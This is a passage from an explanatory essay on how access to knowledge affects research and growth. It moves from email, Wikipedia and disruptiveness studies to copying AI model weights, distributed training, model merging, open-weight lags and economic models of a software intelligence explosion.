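Collaboration did not rise before universities joined, or when only one university in a pair had joined, which suggests that email caused the increase. But universities chose when to join, and Agrawal and Goldfarb had no instrumental variable to rule out other causes.

The chance of publishing together rose most, by 133 per cent, for pairs of one top-ranked and one middle-ranked university, and the effect was strongest between neighbours such as MIT and Northeastern. Pairs of top universities showed no clear change. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email let universities divide the work, with a well-equipped laboratory running an experiment and sending the data to a partner for analysis. They cannot tell whether engineers discovered more in total, because the seven journals had limited space.

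*The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) covers 3,771 life scientists. On average, they did not publish significantly more papers after their university joined BITNET. Output rose by about 13 per cent among women and 17 per cent at universities ranked 26th to 50th, but not at the top 25. The journal version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), uses 3,114 scientists and reports a positive average effect. The average effect is therefore uncertain, but both versions find that women and scientists outside the elite universities gained more.

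*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived. The extra patents came mainly from new teams and were closely related to science. Company inventors without university connections showed no increase, so a general boom in invention probably doesn't explain the result. This is the best evidence that email increased invention as well as co-authorship.

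### A randomised trial on Wikipedia

Universities chose when to join BITNET, but Thompson and Hanley (2017) assigned access at random in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They paid doctoral students $100 each for 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover. In January 2015 they published a random half and held back the rest. The published articles, or the longer pages that absorbed them, averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

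Thompson and Hanley then compared the wording of the articles with that of chemistry papers published before and three to nine months after. They used the same kind of similarity score that Juhász and colleagues applied to manuals and patents. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was 1.48. Publishing an article on Wikipedia raised it by 0.033, or about 2 per cent.

Most of that effect comes from the articles they held back. Similarity to the published articles rose by less than 0.01, while similarity to the unpublished ones fell by about 0.026 as chemists moved on to other subjects. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, and the result is statistically significant. But with only 43 topics, a few that went out of fashion could have changed the estimate considerably.

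In an earlier draft, Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one in every 830 meaningful words in related papers. In the later version, they estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 papers, though perhaps only a few words in any one of them. They assumed that the effect was confined to the 4 per cent of papers most similar to the article. The number of such papers rose by 7 per cent, or 41 papers from the publisher Elsevier, which they scaled up to the whole market.

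The effect on papers' introductions was more than twice as large as the effect on their methods sections. Chemists may have used Wikipedia to describe their field rather than to plan experiments, although nine months is also too short for most new experiments to be published. Papers that resembled the Wikipedia articles were cited as often as others. The trial is therefore strong evidence that free summaries affect how scientists write, but it does not show that the summaries help scientists discover more.

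Free access had the largest effect among scientists in the richest fifth of countries. Thompson and Hanley found no effect in the poorest two-fifths, where journals were hardest to get. Scientists there may have used Wikipedia less or been unable to open the papers it cited.

### One burst of productivity growth

American productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and has had only one strong burst since, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). During that burst, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year. If it would otherwise have grown by 1.5 per cent a year, ten years at 3 per cent would have left it about 16 per cent higher. That is a substantial gain, but it looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity, without a lasting increase in its growth rate.

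In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle credits broadband with adding about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Few Americans had broadband then, so the figure probably reflects computers and networks in general.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the burst to easier access to knowledge. Wikipedia only started in 2001, and free information online was still expanding rapidly when productivity growth slowed. Companies had also bought computers to manage stock, process orders and do their accounts, which could have raised output per hour without helping anyone learn a new technique.

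### Has science become less disruptive?

Some researchers think that science itself has changed for the worse. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which distinguishes work that replaces earlier research from work that builds on it:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If F, B and R over five years are 10, 4 and 6, the score is (10 − 4)/(10 + 4 + 6), or 0.3.

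Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it made earlier models obsolete. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22, because it made those theorems more useful. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

Between 1945 and 2010, papers' average disruptiveness score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, but they became a much smaller share of a growing total.

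Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blame the decline on database errors. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries were more common in the early decades. A software bug had also hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the original chart of scores, although the analysis included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers listed without references in another database and found that 93 did have references.

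In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the problem was the second database, which included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, all of which rarely cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues had used, and it properly recorded the references for 45 of those. Even with their critics' adjustment for papers without references, they found that the average score fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

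The reply makes a good case that disruptiveness did decline. But the adjusted fall of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the falls in the original averages. This comparison is rough because the adjustment also allows for changes in citation habits. The decline is probably real but much smaller than it first appeared.

The internet cannot explain most of the decline in disruptiveness, however large that decline was. The original disruption scores fell fastest in the decades after 1945, long before scientists could search online, and the decline in patents' scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005. The scores also show no sign that the internet made science more disruptive.

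### Did online search narrow what scientists read?

In 2008 the sociologist James Evans argued in the journal *Science* that online access had narrowed research. As more journals went online, scientists tended to cite newer articles and to concentrate their citations on fewer of them. He reasoned that people who leaf through a printed volume come across work they were not looking for, whereas search engines and links quickly lead them to what their colleagues already cite. This resembles Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which fully connected groups all followed the same path.

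Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault replied in 2009 that citations were becoming more widely spread, not more concentrated. Park and colleagues' figures also show a shift towards citing older papers between 1945 and 2010. Neither finding fully refutes Evans, who was trying to isolate the effect of online access from other trends, because online search could have slowed the spread of citations without reversing it. But if online search did narrow what researchers read, the effect was too weak to outweigh those other trends.

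Wikipedia may direct attention in a similar way. In one of Thompson and Hanley's analyses, papers listed as references in the published articles received 91 per cent more citations than those listed in the unpublished ones. Another analysis of the same 107 references found no significant difference, so the evidence is weak.

### Why did so much access bring so little growth?

Copying may no longer have been the bottleneck. By 2017 the English Wikipedia contained about 1.8 billion words, which would take 60 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Erin Leahey, who worked on the disruptiveness studies, suggests in Advanced Science News' *With fewer disruptive studies, is science becoming an echo chamber?* that administrative duties keep academics from reading more widely.

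The BITNET results fit this explanation. Scientists at middle-ranked universities, who had fewer colleagues and resources nearby, published more once they had email. Those at the top 25 did not, perhaps because they already had more reading and potential collaborators than they had time for. Online search also saves scientists time finding papers, but not understanding difficult ones.

Another possibility is that ideas became harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues estimate. In the earlier worked example, a permanent improvement in access raised growth only temporarily. A burst of growth followed by a slowdown fits that prediction, but it would also fit a one-time gain from installing computers. Fort and colleagues' evidence that patents per dollar of research rose is another reason to doubt that ideas became harder to find.

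Official statistics may also have missed much of the benefit, since national income figures leave out most of what free services such as Wikipedia are worth to their users. But the missing benefit would have to be very large to offset a slowdown in productivity growth. If growth fell from 3 to 1.5 per cent a year, output after ten years would be about 14 per cent lower than if growth had stayed at 3 per cent. American output per person was about $57,000 in 2015, so closing that gap would take roughly $9,000 a year in unmeasured benefits for every American. Free services may well be worth a lot to their users, but this explanation works poorly for science. If the internet had greatly accelerated discovery, companies would eventually have sold many of the resulting products, and those sales would appear in the statistics.

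Finally, growth might have been even lower without the internet. No large rich country went without it, so nobody can observe the alternative. Suppose the internet made research 10 per cent more effective everywhere. In the worked example with φ = −2, growth would rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent at first, and productivity would eventually be about 3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists could easily overlook a gain that small among ordinary economic fluctuations.

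These explanations are compatible, but limited attention has the most direct evidence because it also helps explain which scientists gained. The last calculation shows that the internet could have helped science considerably without producing a visible boom.

### What does the computer era imply for AI?

Coyle expects AI to transform the economy and then become so cheap that it makes up only a small part of it, as printing and electricity did. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2 per cent of British output and printing about 0.5 per cent. Modern life depends on both, but Coyle argues that neither drives growth any longer. If AI makes many kinds of mental work cheap, spending will shift towards things that remain scarce,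 such as trust and human relationships.

The best reply is that an industry's share of output does not measure its contribution to growth. Research is a small part of the economy, yet it is the source of new ideas in the idea production function. If AI did much of researchers' work, spending on AI could remain small while the discoveries raised output in every other industry. Coyle accepts that AI might dramatically speed up discovery, but adds that the effect on growth depends on how much people value the discoveries. The original argument is therefore more persuasive about AI as a product than about AI as a researcher. Even if AI does research, Aghion, Jones and Jones's point about bottlenecks applies, because producing ideas more easily does not make clinical trials faster.

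Frey doubts that AI will match even the brief computer boom. Computers made it easier to calculate and find information, and people could usually rely on the result. AI systems produce the work itself, and their mistakes can look convincing, so someone with expertise has to check it. Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". In one study of customer support, where answers were fairly standard and easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 per cent. But AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 19 per cent in a trial where they worked on their own projects.

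The contrast with computers is less sharp than Frey suggests. Anyone could publish on the web, so readers still had to decide what to believe. Mokyr counted verification as part of access cost long before chatbots existed. The programming trial is also weak evidence about current systems because it used early-2025 tools, which later models have far surpassed.

A stronger reply is that checking can become easier too. Programmers can run automatic tests on code, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Frey agrees that AI can speed up work when its output is easy to test, so the disagreement is largely about how much valuable work fits that description. Where people must still do the checking, the time it takes limits the gain. If checking a legal brief takes 40 per cent as long as writing one, a lawyer who gets perfect drafts instantly can produce at most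 two and a half times as many.

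## How does copying a model's weights differ from writing and print?

The internet made text almost free to copy and send, but someone still had to read and understand it. Copying an AI model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, removes that step for the machine that receives them.

### The cost of a copy

Some publicly downloadable models now have more than a trillion weights. Tunguz (2026), an investor, lists Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July with 2.8 trillion.

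At 8 bits per weight, a trillion weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second line sends that in a little over 13 minutes. Kimi K3's weights would take 37 minutes on the same line. Over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, the one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours.

The Toulouse manuscript is much smaller. If each side of its 170 folios holds 300 words, it contains about 100,000 words, or 600 kilobytes, and the faster line can send it in half a millisecond. But reading it at 250 words a minute takes almost seven hours, and the reader then has to practise the techniques it describes.

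| | Sending it over a 10-gigabit line | Learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a 100,000-word manual | 0.5 milliseconds | 7 hours of reading, then practice |
| A craft | Impossible | 3 to 7 years of apprenticeship |
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 13 minutes | Nothing further for the receiving machine |

This comparison makes copying weights look faster than it is, because it leaves out the time needed to train the model. Training resembles typesetting in that the producer does a large amount of work once, and every copy benefits. If training took 100 days and the developer then ran 10,000 copies, the training time would average about 14 minutes per copy. A master, by contrast, had to repeat the whole apprenticeship for every new craftsman.

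The size of the file is also a poor measure of how much skill it holds, though it is a good guide to how long copying takes. A network of random numbers fills the same terabyte and can do nothing useful. The research group Epoch AI (2026) rates models on an index that combines many tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion weights, scores 144.9, and a model from the same series with 235 billion weights scores 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

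Exact copying prevents the losses that accumulate when people learn from one another. A computer can compare a copied file with the original and resend any part that differs, so the tenth copy in a chain is the same as the first, including any mistakes.

Finding the right knowledge still takes work. Weights have no table of contents, so users find out what a model can do by looking up test scores or giving it tasks. They also have to check the results.

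### A copy that can work

A book passes on knowledge that someone has written down, and each reader still has to learn it. A model's weights also hold tacit skill, which developers can copy without first putting it into words. But people cannot learn that skill by reading the weights. An engineer who downloads a model that writes good software does not become a better programmer by doing so, and might learn more from a textbook.

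An engineer who copies a model's weights gets an additional worker wherever there is hardware to run the copy, whereas printed manuals add no workers until people have studied them. In the idea production function, cheaper books mainly let existing researchers use more of A, the stock of ideas. If a model can do research, copying it also increases R, the amount of research effort.

Copying a model's weights lets it start work in a second place without leaving the first. The foreign instructors whom Meiji Japan hired show how useful this would have been. Each had spent years learning, and one who went to Japan could not work in a British mill at the same time.

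Hardware limits how widely copied weights can be used. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, a trillion-weight model needs five chips just to hold its weights at 8 bits each, and Kimi K3 needs 14. One set of chips can usually serve many users at once, but someone must buy and power the chips. A model also needs a robot, or a person who follows its instructions, to do physical work such as squeezing a handful of moulding sand.

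Copies also provide less variety than the same number of people. A thousand apprentices would differ in talent and habits, while a thousand copies of one model start with the same strengths and blind spots and differ only in their instructions, the information they receive and some randomness in their answers. Extra copies therefore add a lot of labour but much less of the variation that makes a large population useful in Henrich's model.

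### What separate copies learn later

Copying a model's weights spreads what the model learned in training, but it does not pool what the copies learn afterwards. Suppose a hospital and a shipyard install the same model and spend a year correcting its mistakes. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so the corrections stay in each organisation's instructions and saved notes. Even if both retrain their copies, the hospital gains nothing from what the shipyard taught its copy. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), the computer scientist Richard Sutton described the purpose of most machine learning as moving human knowledge into "static, non-learning AI".

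Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks digital systems have a huge advantage over people because they can pool what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) explains that no two brains are alike, so one person cannot load another's connections and a pupil has to learn slowly, by imitating what a teacher says and does. Identical digital models can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the data.

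Hinton's figures suggest that models share far more information by exchanging weights than people do by speaking. Stellar Moments, a set of lecture notes, reports an estimate that a spoken sentence conveys about 100 bits, while two models that average their weights share a billion, ten million times as many. Hinton says in a 2026 podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* includes the abstract of a 2025 lecture, which calls digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

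Hinton is right about the mechanism, which developers use whenever they train a large model on many machines. But the ratio measures bits sent rather than skill gained, and the argument applies only to copies that exchange updates. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it", which is true of copies trained together but not of the copies at the hospital and the shipyard.

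### Pooling during training

In the standard form of joint training, each copy receives different data and calculates a gradient, which lists how each weight should change to reduce the copy's errors. At every step, the copies average their gradients and all make the same change, so they remain identical. This requires very fast connections, and the others must wait for the slowest machine.

A method called DiLoCo lets the copies train separately for a while before they combine what they have learned:

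Δ = average of (θ_old − θ_copy)

θ_old stands for the weights that all the copies started from, and θ_copy for the weights that one of them has reached. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two copies move it to 1.10 and 1.30, Δ is −0.20. Plain averaging would set the shared weight to 1.20. DiLoCo also takes account of the direction of earlier updates, which produces much better models than plain averaging.

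Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested a version in which the copies do not wait for one another. They divided the weights into 24 parts and exchanged each part once every 24 steps. Eight copies of a model with 5 billion weights trained in this way on a trillion pieces of text:

| Average score | Exchange at every step | Decoupled DiLoCo |
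|---|---|---|
| Text tests | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Image tests | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Connection capacity needed | 100% | About 1% |

The copies learned almost as much despite skipping 23 out of every 24 exchanges, so a count of bits can be a misleading measure of learning. If the same were true of Hinton's example, the ratio of ten million would fall to about 400,000, which is still a very large advantage.

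Other experiments find a greater loss of quality. *AutoLoCo* (2026) measures error in predicting text, so lower scores are better. It reports 2.723 for standard training (with an exchange at every step), 2.802 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.784 for its own method, which chooses when to exchange. With that method, the model gave the correct next piece of text about 6 per cent less probability, on average, than the model from standard training did. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise concludes that DiLoCo reduces communication but combines the copies' learning less well.

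Douillard and colleagues find that their method performs better relative to standard training as models grow. But their largest model had 9 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-weight model.

The hospital and the shipyard could use a similar approach. DiLoCo grew out of federated learning, which is meant for cases where privacy or slow connections prevent people from pooling their data. The two organisations would exchange weight changes and keep their records to themselves. But they would have to agree to train together from the start and combine those changes regularly.

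### Pooling afterwards

Merging is meant for organisations that have already trained their copies separately. The simplest method, task arithmetic, works out how each retrained version differs from the original and adds up the differences:

merged weights = W₀ + λ × [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + …]

W₀ is the original model, W₁ and W₂ are the retrained versions, and λ scales the total change. Suppose λ is 1 and a particular weight starts at 1.0. If the hospital's training raises it to 1.2 and the shipyard's leaves it alone, the merged weight is 1.2. If the shipyard's training instead lowers it to 0.8, the two changes cancel out and the merged weight is 1.0.

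Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested how well merging works for models that nobody had designed to be merged. They took four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, found 12 publicly available retrained versions of each, and merged random selections of them. Of the six methods, only task arithmetic reliably beat both the original model and the best single version. The gain was generally less than 1 per cent, averaged over 16 tests. More elaborate methods, including one that discards conflicting changes, mostly did no better than the original model.

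Although the average gains from merging are small, Hitit and colleagues cite earlier studies in which merged models kept much of each version's skill in its own field without surpassing it. A merged model might therefore be fairly good at both hospital and shipyard work, but no better at either than the version its owner already had.

Merging more versions of a model soon brings little further benefit, and sometimes does harm. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) combines up to nine specialised models and finds that the first six typically provide 90 per cent of the improvement. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), which used PaLM-2, an older Google model, merging eight versions instead of two cut the score on the tasks they were trained for from 0.66 to 0.39. When the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, the score fell only from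 0.91 to 0.86.

These methods also need versions of the same original model. Two models with different starting points may use the same position in the file for unrelated purposes, so someone would first have to match up their parts.

Distillation avoids this problem because one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher, so the two can have entirely different designs. The teacher answers many questions, and training adjusts the student until it gives similar answers. A developer with full access to the teacher can also pass on the probability it gave to every alternative word, which is more informative than the chosen word alone.

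Distillation is like the slow kind of learning that Hinton describes among people, and like the apprentices' "stealing with their eyes". The student model acquires only what the questions bring out. If the shipyard asked the hospital's model only about drug doses, its own model would be unlikely to learn how to read X-rays. How much of the skill the student acquires depends on the questions, the student's size and how long it trains, so no single percentage describes all distillation.

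Models can also share what they have found through written notes, which other copies can read without changing any model's weights. Notes work between any two models, and people can check them. But they hold only codified knowledge, so they have the same limits as a craft manual. They may work better than a manual between copies of the same model, because the writer can leave out everything that both already know.

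Notes also take time to read. If 10,000 copies each wrote 500 words a day, they would produce 5 million words each day, about 50 times the length of the Toulouse manuscript. A person or program would have to decide which notes were worth reading, much as editors of encyclopedias and periodicals did in the eighteenth century.

### How quickly do other organisations catch up?

Rivals cannot copy weights that a developer keeps private. The companies with the most capable models mostly sell access over the internet without releasing the weights. Others publish theirs, and the gap between the two groups roughly measures how fast the ability to build such models spreads.

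Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

Tests of particular skills suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes results for cybersecurity and for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an analysis of cyber skills by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight tests whose questions are private with nine whose questions are public:

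| Source | What the tests covered | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
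| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows are a reason for caution about the shortest lags. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes without meaning to, but not to questions they have never seen. Four months is therefore probably near the low end.

These figures measure how long other organisations take to reproduce a skill, not how long it takes to copy weights. Developers still train new leading models largely from scratch, and a rival has to do the same, with help from published research and perhaps from the leading model's outputs. The lag is still short by historical standards. Countries adopted the technologies in Comin and Hobijn's study an average of 45 years after their invention. The comparison is loose, because that study covers using a technology rather than reproducing it, and people in many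 countries can use a closed model soon after its release.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can have the file within hours, but wide use is harder to achieve. An organisation that cannot afford 14 chips for Kimi K3 has to rent access or choose a smaller model. This resembles Comin and Mestieri's finding that technologies now reach poor countries quickly but people there use them less intensively. Low prices may help to widen use. Tunguz calculates that the cheapest leading open model costs about 90 per cent less to use than GPT-5.2.

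### Are large models a new kind of print?

The idea of copying workers assumes that a model can do work of its own. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) think that treating models as intelligent agents is a mistake. James Evans is the sociologist who argued that online journals had narrowed research.

In their view, a large model lets people use information that others have gathered, as writing, print and internet search do. It also reorganises that information, as markets and bureaucracies do. A price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how knowledge passes between minds, and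 describes language models as a new form of information retrieval.

Farrell and colleagues contrast this with how people act on a changing world, revise their beliefs when the evidence changes, and set themselves new goals. If nobody did these things, a cultural technology would have nothing new to pass on. They accept that an artificial system might do them one day, but in March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from doing so. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

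This describes well where a language model's knowledge comes from, and it explains why a chatbot can be useful in the way a library is, without discovering anything. But some AI systems had already learned things that no person knew. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with no examples of human play and learned the board game Go in three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself. *Machine culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, reports that the system rediscovered human strategies and then found better ones.

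People learned from these systems in turn. The quality of professional Go players' decisions hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after an earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Some players copied the program's moves, while others developed moves that neither people nor the program had used before. Here a machine added to human culture as well as transmitting it. Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who has won and the program could test moves without outside help.

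In 2023 Brinkmann and colleagues drew a sharp contrast between AlphaGo and language models, which mainly reproduced what people had written. That contrast has since weakened, because an agent built on a language model can run a program, read the error message, change its plan and try again. It is responding to evidence from its own actions, even if those actions take place on a computer. By 2026 both Epoch AI and the UK institute were rating models on their cyber skills. An agent can attempt to break into a network itself, rather than just direct a reader to a book on the subject as a library catalogue would.

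*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents both the view that AI models are a cultural technology and evidence that AI generates new strategies and scientific results. That evidence is compatible with models being partly a cultural technology. The stronger claim that they are only a cultural technology fits a chatbot that summarises documents much better than an agent that tests its own work. Agents still get most of their knowledge, and usually their goals, from people, but a copied agent can do useful work without a human reader to apply what it knows.

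Farrell and colleagues' worry about uniformity becomes more serious if copies do work as agents. They expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. If copies of one model did much of the world's research, they would tend to miss the same things, like the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment that never completed both paths. Farrell and colleagues suggest building groups of different models that debate one another and combine their perspectives. This could be expensive, because a genuinely different model may need its own training run, while another copy of an existing model needs only hardware and power.

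## How much could weight copying speed up the growth of AI capability?

Researchers who could acquire any existing skill instantly would still have to do new research themselves, which limits how much perfect transmission can help them. Each copy of a model that can do research, by contrast, adds a worker and saves the time it would have taken to train one.

### Saving time and adding workers

Suppose a share s of all research effort goes on relearning what somebody else already knows. With perfect transmission, researchers could spend all their time on new work instead of only 1 − s of it, so research would speed up by a factor of at most

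1 / (1 − s)

Weight copying could speed up a field at most twofold if the field spends half its time catching up (s = 0.5), and at most fivefold if it spends four-fifths (s = 0.8). Nobody has measured s for AI research.

Extra copies have no such limit, since they directly increase the amount of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that anyone with enough chips to train a leading model in early 2025 could have used them to run hundreds of thousands of copies. This number rises as models grow. Under the usual rule for training language models, a hundred times as much computing power produces a model ten times as large, which takes about ten times as much computing power to run, so the larger set of chips can run about ten times as many copies.

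However, each copy may do less work than a human researcher. If a model needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

We can compare the two effects using the idea production function. For AI software, A is the amount of useful work that a fixed set of chips can do. The table uses λ = 1 and sets φ to either −2, the estimate for the whole American economy, or 0.29, which follows from one of the estimates for AI that Eth and Davidson report.

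| Change | Research effort | Eventual gain in A if φ = −2 | Eventual gain in A if φ = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect transmission, s = 0.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Perfect transmission, s = 0.8 | 5 times | 1.7 times | 9.5 times |
| A hundred times as many researchers | 100 times | 4.6 times | 630 times |
| Copies that multiply as software improves | Rises with A | Growth slows down | Growth accelerates |

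The first three rows are level effects, even where the gain is very large. Eth and Davidson estimate that the doubling time of AI software was roughly six months in 2025. At that pace, and with φ = 0.29, perfect transmission with s = 0.5 would eventually put the field about eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A hundredfold increase in researchers would put it four to five years ahead.

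The last row differs because better software lets the same chips run more copies, and those copies then improve the software further. If the number of copies is proportional to A, replacing R with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ + φ − 1)

Growth accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1 and slows if it is less, so when λ is 1, any φ above zero is enough for acceleration. With a constant number of human researchers, φ would have to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, and few estimates for any field come close to that. The possibility of acceleration therefore comes from copying workers, not from easier learning alone.

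### Twice the chips, more than twice the output

A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* argues that doubling a developer's chips therefore more than doubles what its models can produce.

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that twice as much computing power for running a model gives twice the output, because it runs twice as many copies. The second is that developers can trade computing power used in training against computing power used in running the model. For example, a less thoroughly trained model can sometimes match a better one if it tries a problem many times and a checking step picks out the best answer. If T is the computing power that goes into training and I is the computing power for running copies, the two assumptions together imply

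output ∝ I × T^c

The exponent c measures how well training substitutes for running. If c is 1, ten times as much training lets a model produce the same output with a tenth of the compute for running it. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling the stock of chips doubles both I and T, so output rises fourfold if c is 1.

A human workforce gets no such bonus from its size alone, because each additional worker must be educated separately. Epoch AI accepts that the bonus has limits, since the trade between training and running typically works over a few orders of magnitude and must end once more training no longer improves performance at a task. The calculation also leaves out the fall in prices that would follow if AI systems produced much more of the same thing.

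Getting four times the output from twice the chips is a one-time gain if the developer expands only once, but it raises the growth rate if the supply of chips keeps growing. Suppose chips increase by 10 per cent a year and copies can do all the research. With c = 1, research effort grows by about 20 per cent a year. Even with φ = −2, the stock of ideas could then grow by nearly 7 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent in the earlier example. This would last as long as both the supply of chips and the benefits of training kept growing.

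Growth accelerates only if the output is used to produce more chips. Epoch AI describes an imaginary economy in which AI systems manufacture chips and every new chip goes back into the economy, with half of the chips training models and half running copies. Epoch AI says that each doubling of chips also doubles training, which would double the growth rate when c is 1. Its equations give a somewhat weaker result because training builds up with a delay: once the stock is large, each doubling of chips raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent. The economy still accelerates without limit, but the model assumes that chips never wear out and factories never run short of materials, so it illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

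### Copies that improve their own software

Factories take years to build, so Eth and Davidson ask whether progress could accelerate without new chips once AI systems could do all the work of improving AI software. They call such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes it from feedback loops in which AI also designs better chips or produces more of them, as in Epoch AI's imaginary economy.

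Eth and Davidson start with a single AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient and the same chips can run two systems. What happens next depends on how much harder the following doubling is:

- If it takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out.
- If it takes three papers and the one after takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then 1.1 months. The times add up to 8 months, by which point the model predicts infinite efficiency.

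Returns diminish in both cases, since each doubling takes more papers than the last. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

They summarise this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. When λ is 1, r equals 1/(1 − φ), so their dividing line of r = 1 is the same as φ = 0. If the first doubling takes one month, the model gives these results:

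| r | φ | Time each doubling takes compared with the last | Software after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | −2 | 4 times as long | 6 times as good |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 35% longer | 46 times as good |
| 1 | 0 | The same | 4,096 times as good |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 18% shorter | No limit after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 37% shorter | No limit after 2.7 months |

Real progress cannot be infinite, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. They chose the one-month starting point largely for illustration. They estimate that AI has recently improved roughly 64-fold a year, including the growth in hardware. Even with r = 0.7, where progress slows over time, AI could therefore keep improving at a similar pace for a year without any new chips.

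The evidence on r comes mostly from comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently AI systems learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1. Most of the central estimates support this conclusion, but the range for image recognition, which they consider the most relevant field, includes values that imply a fizzle as well as values that imply an explosion.

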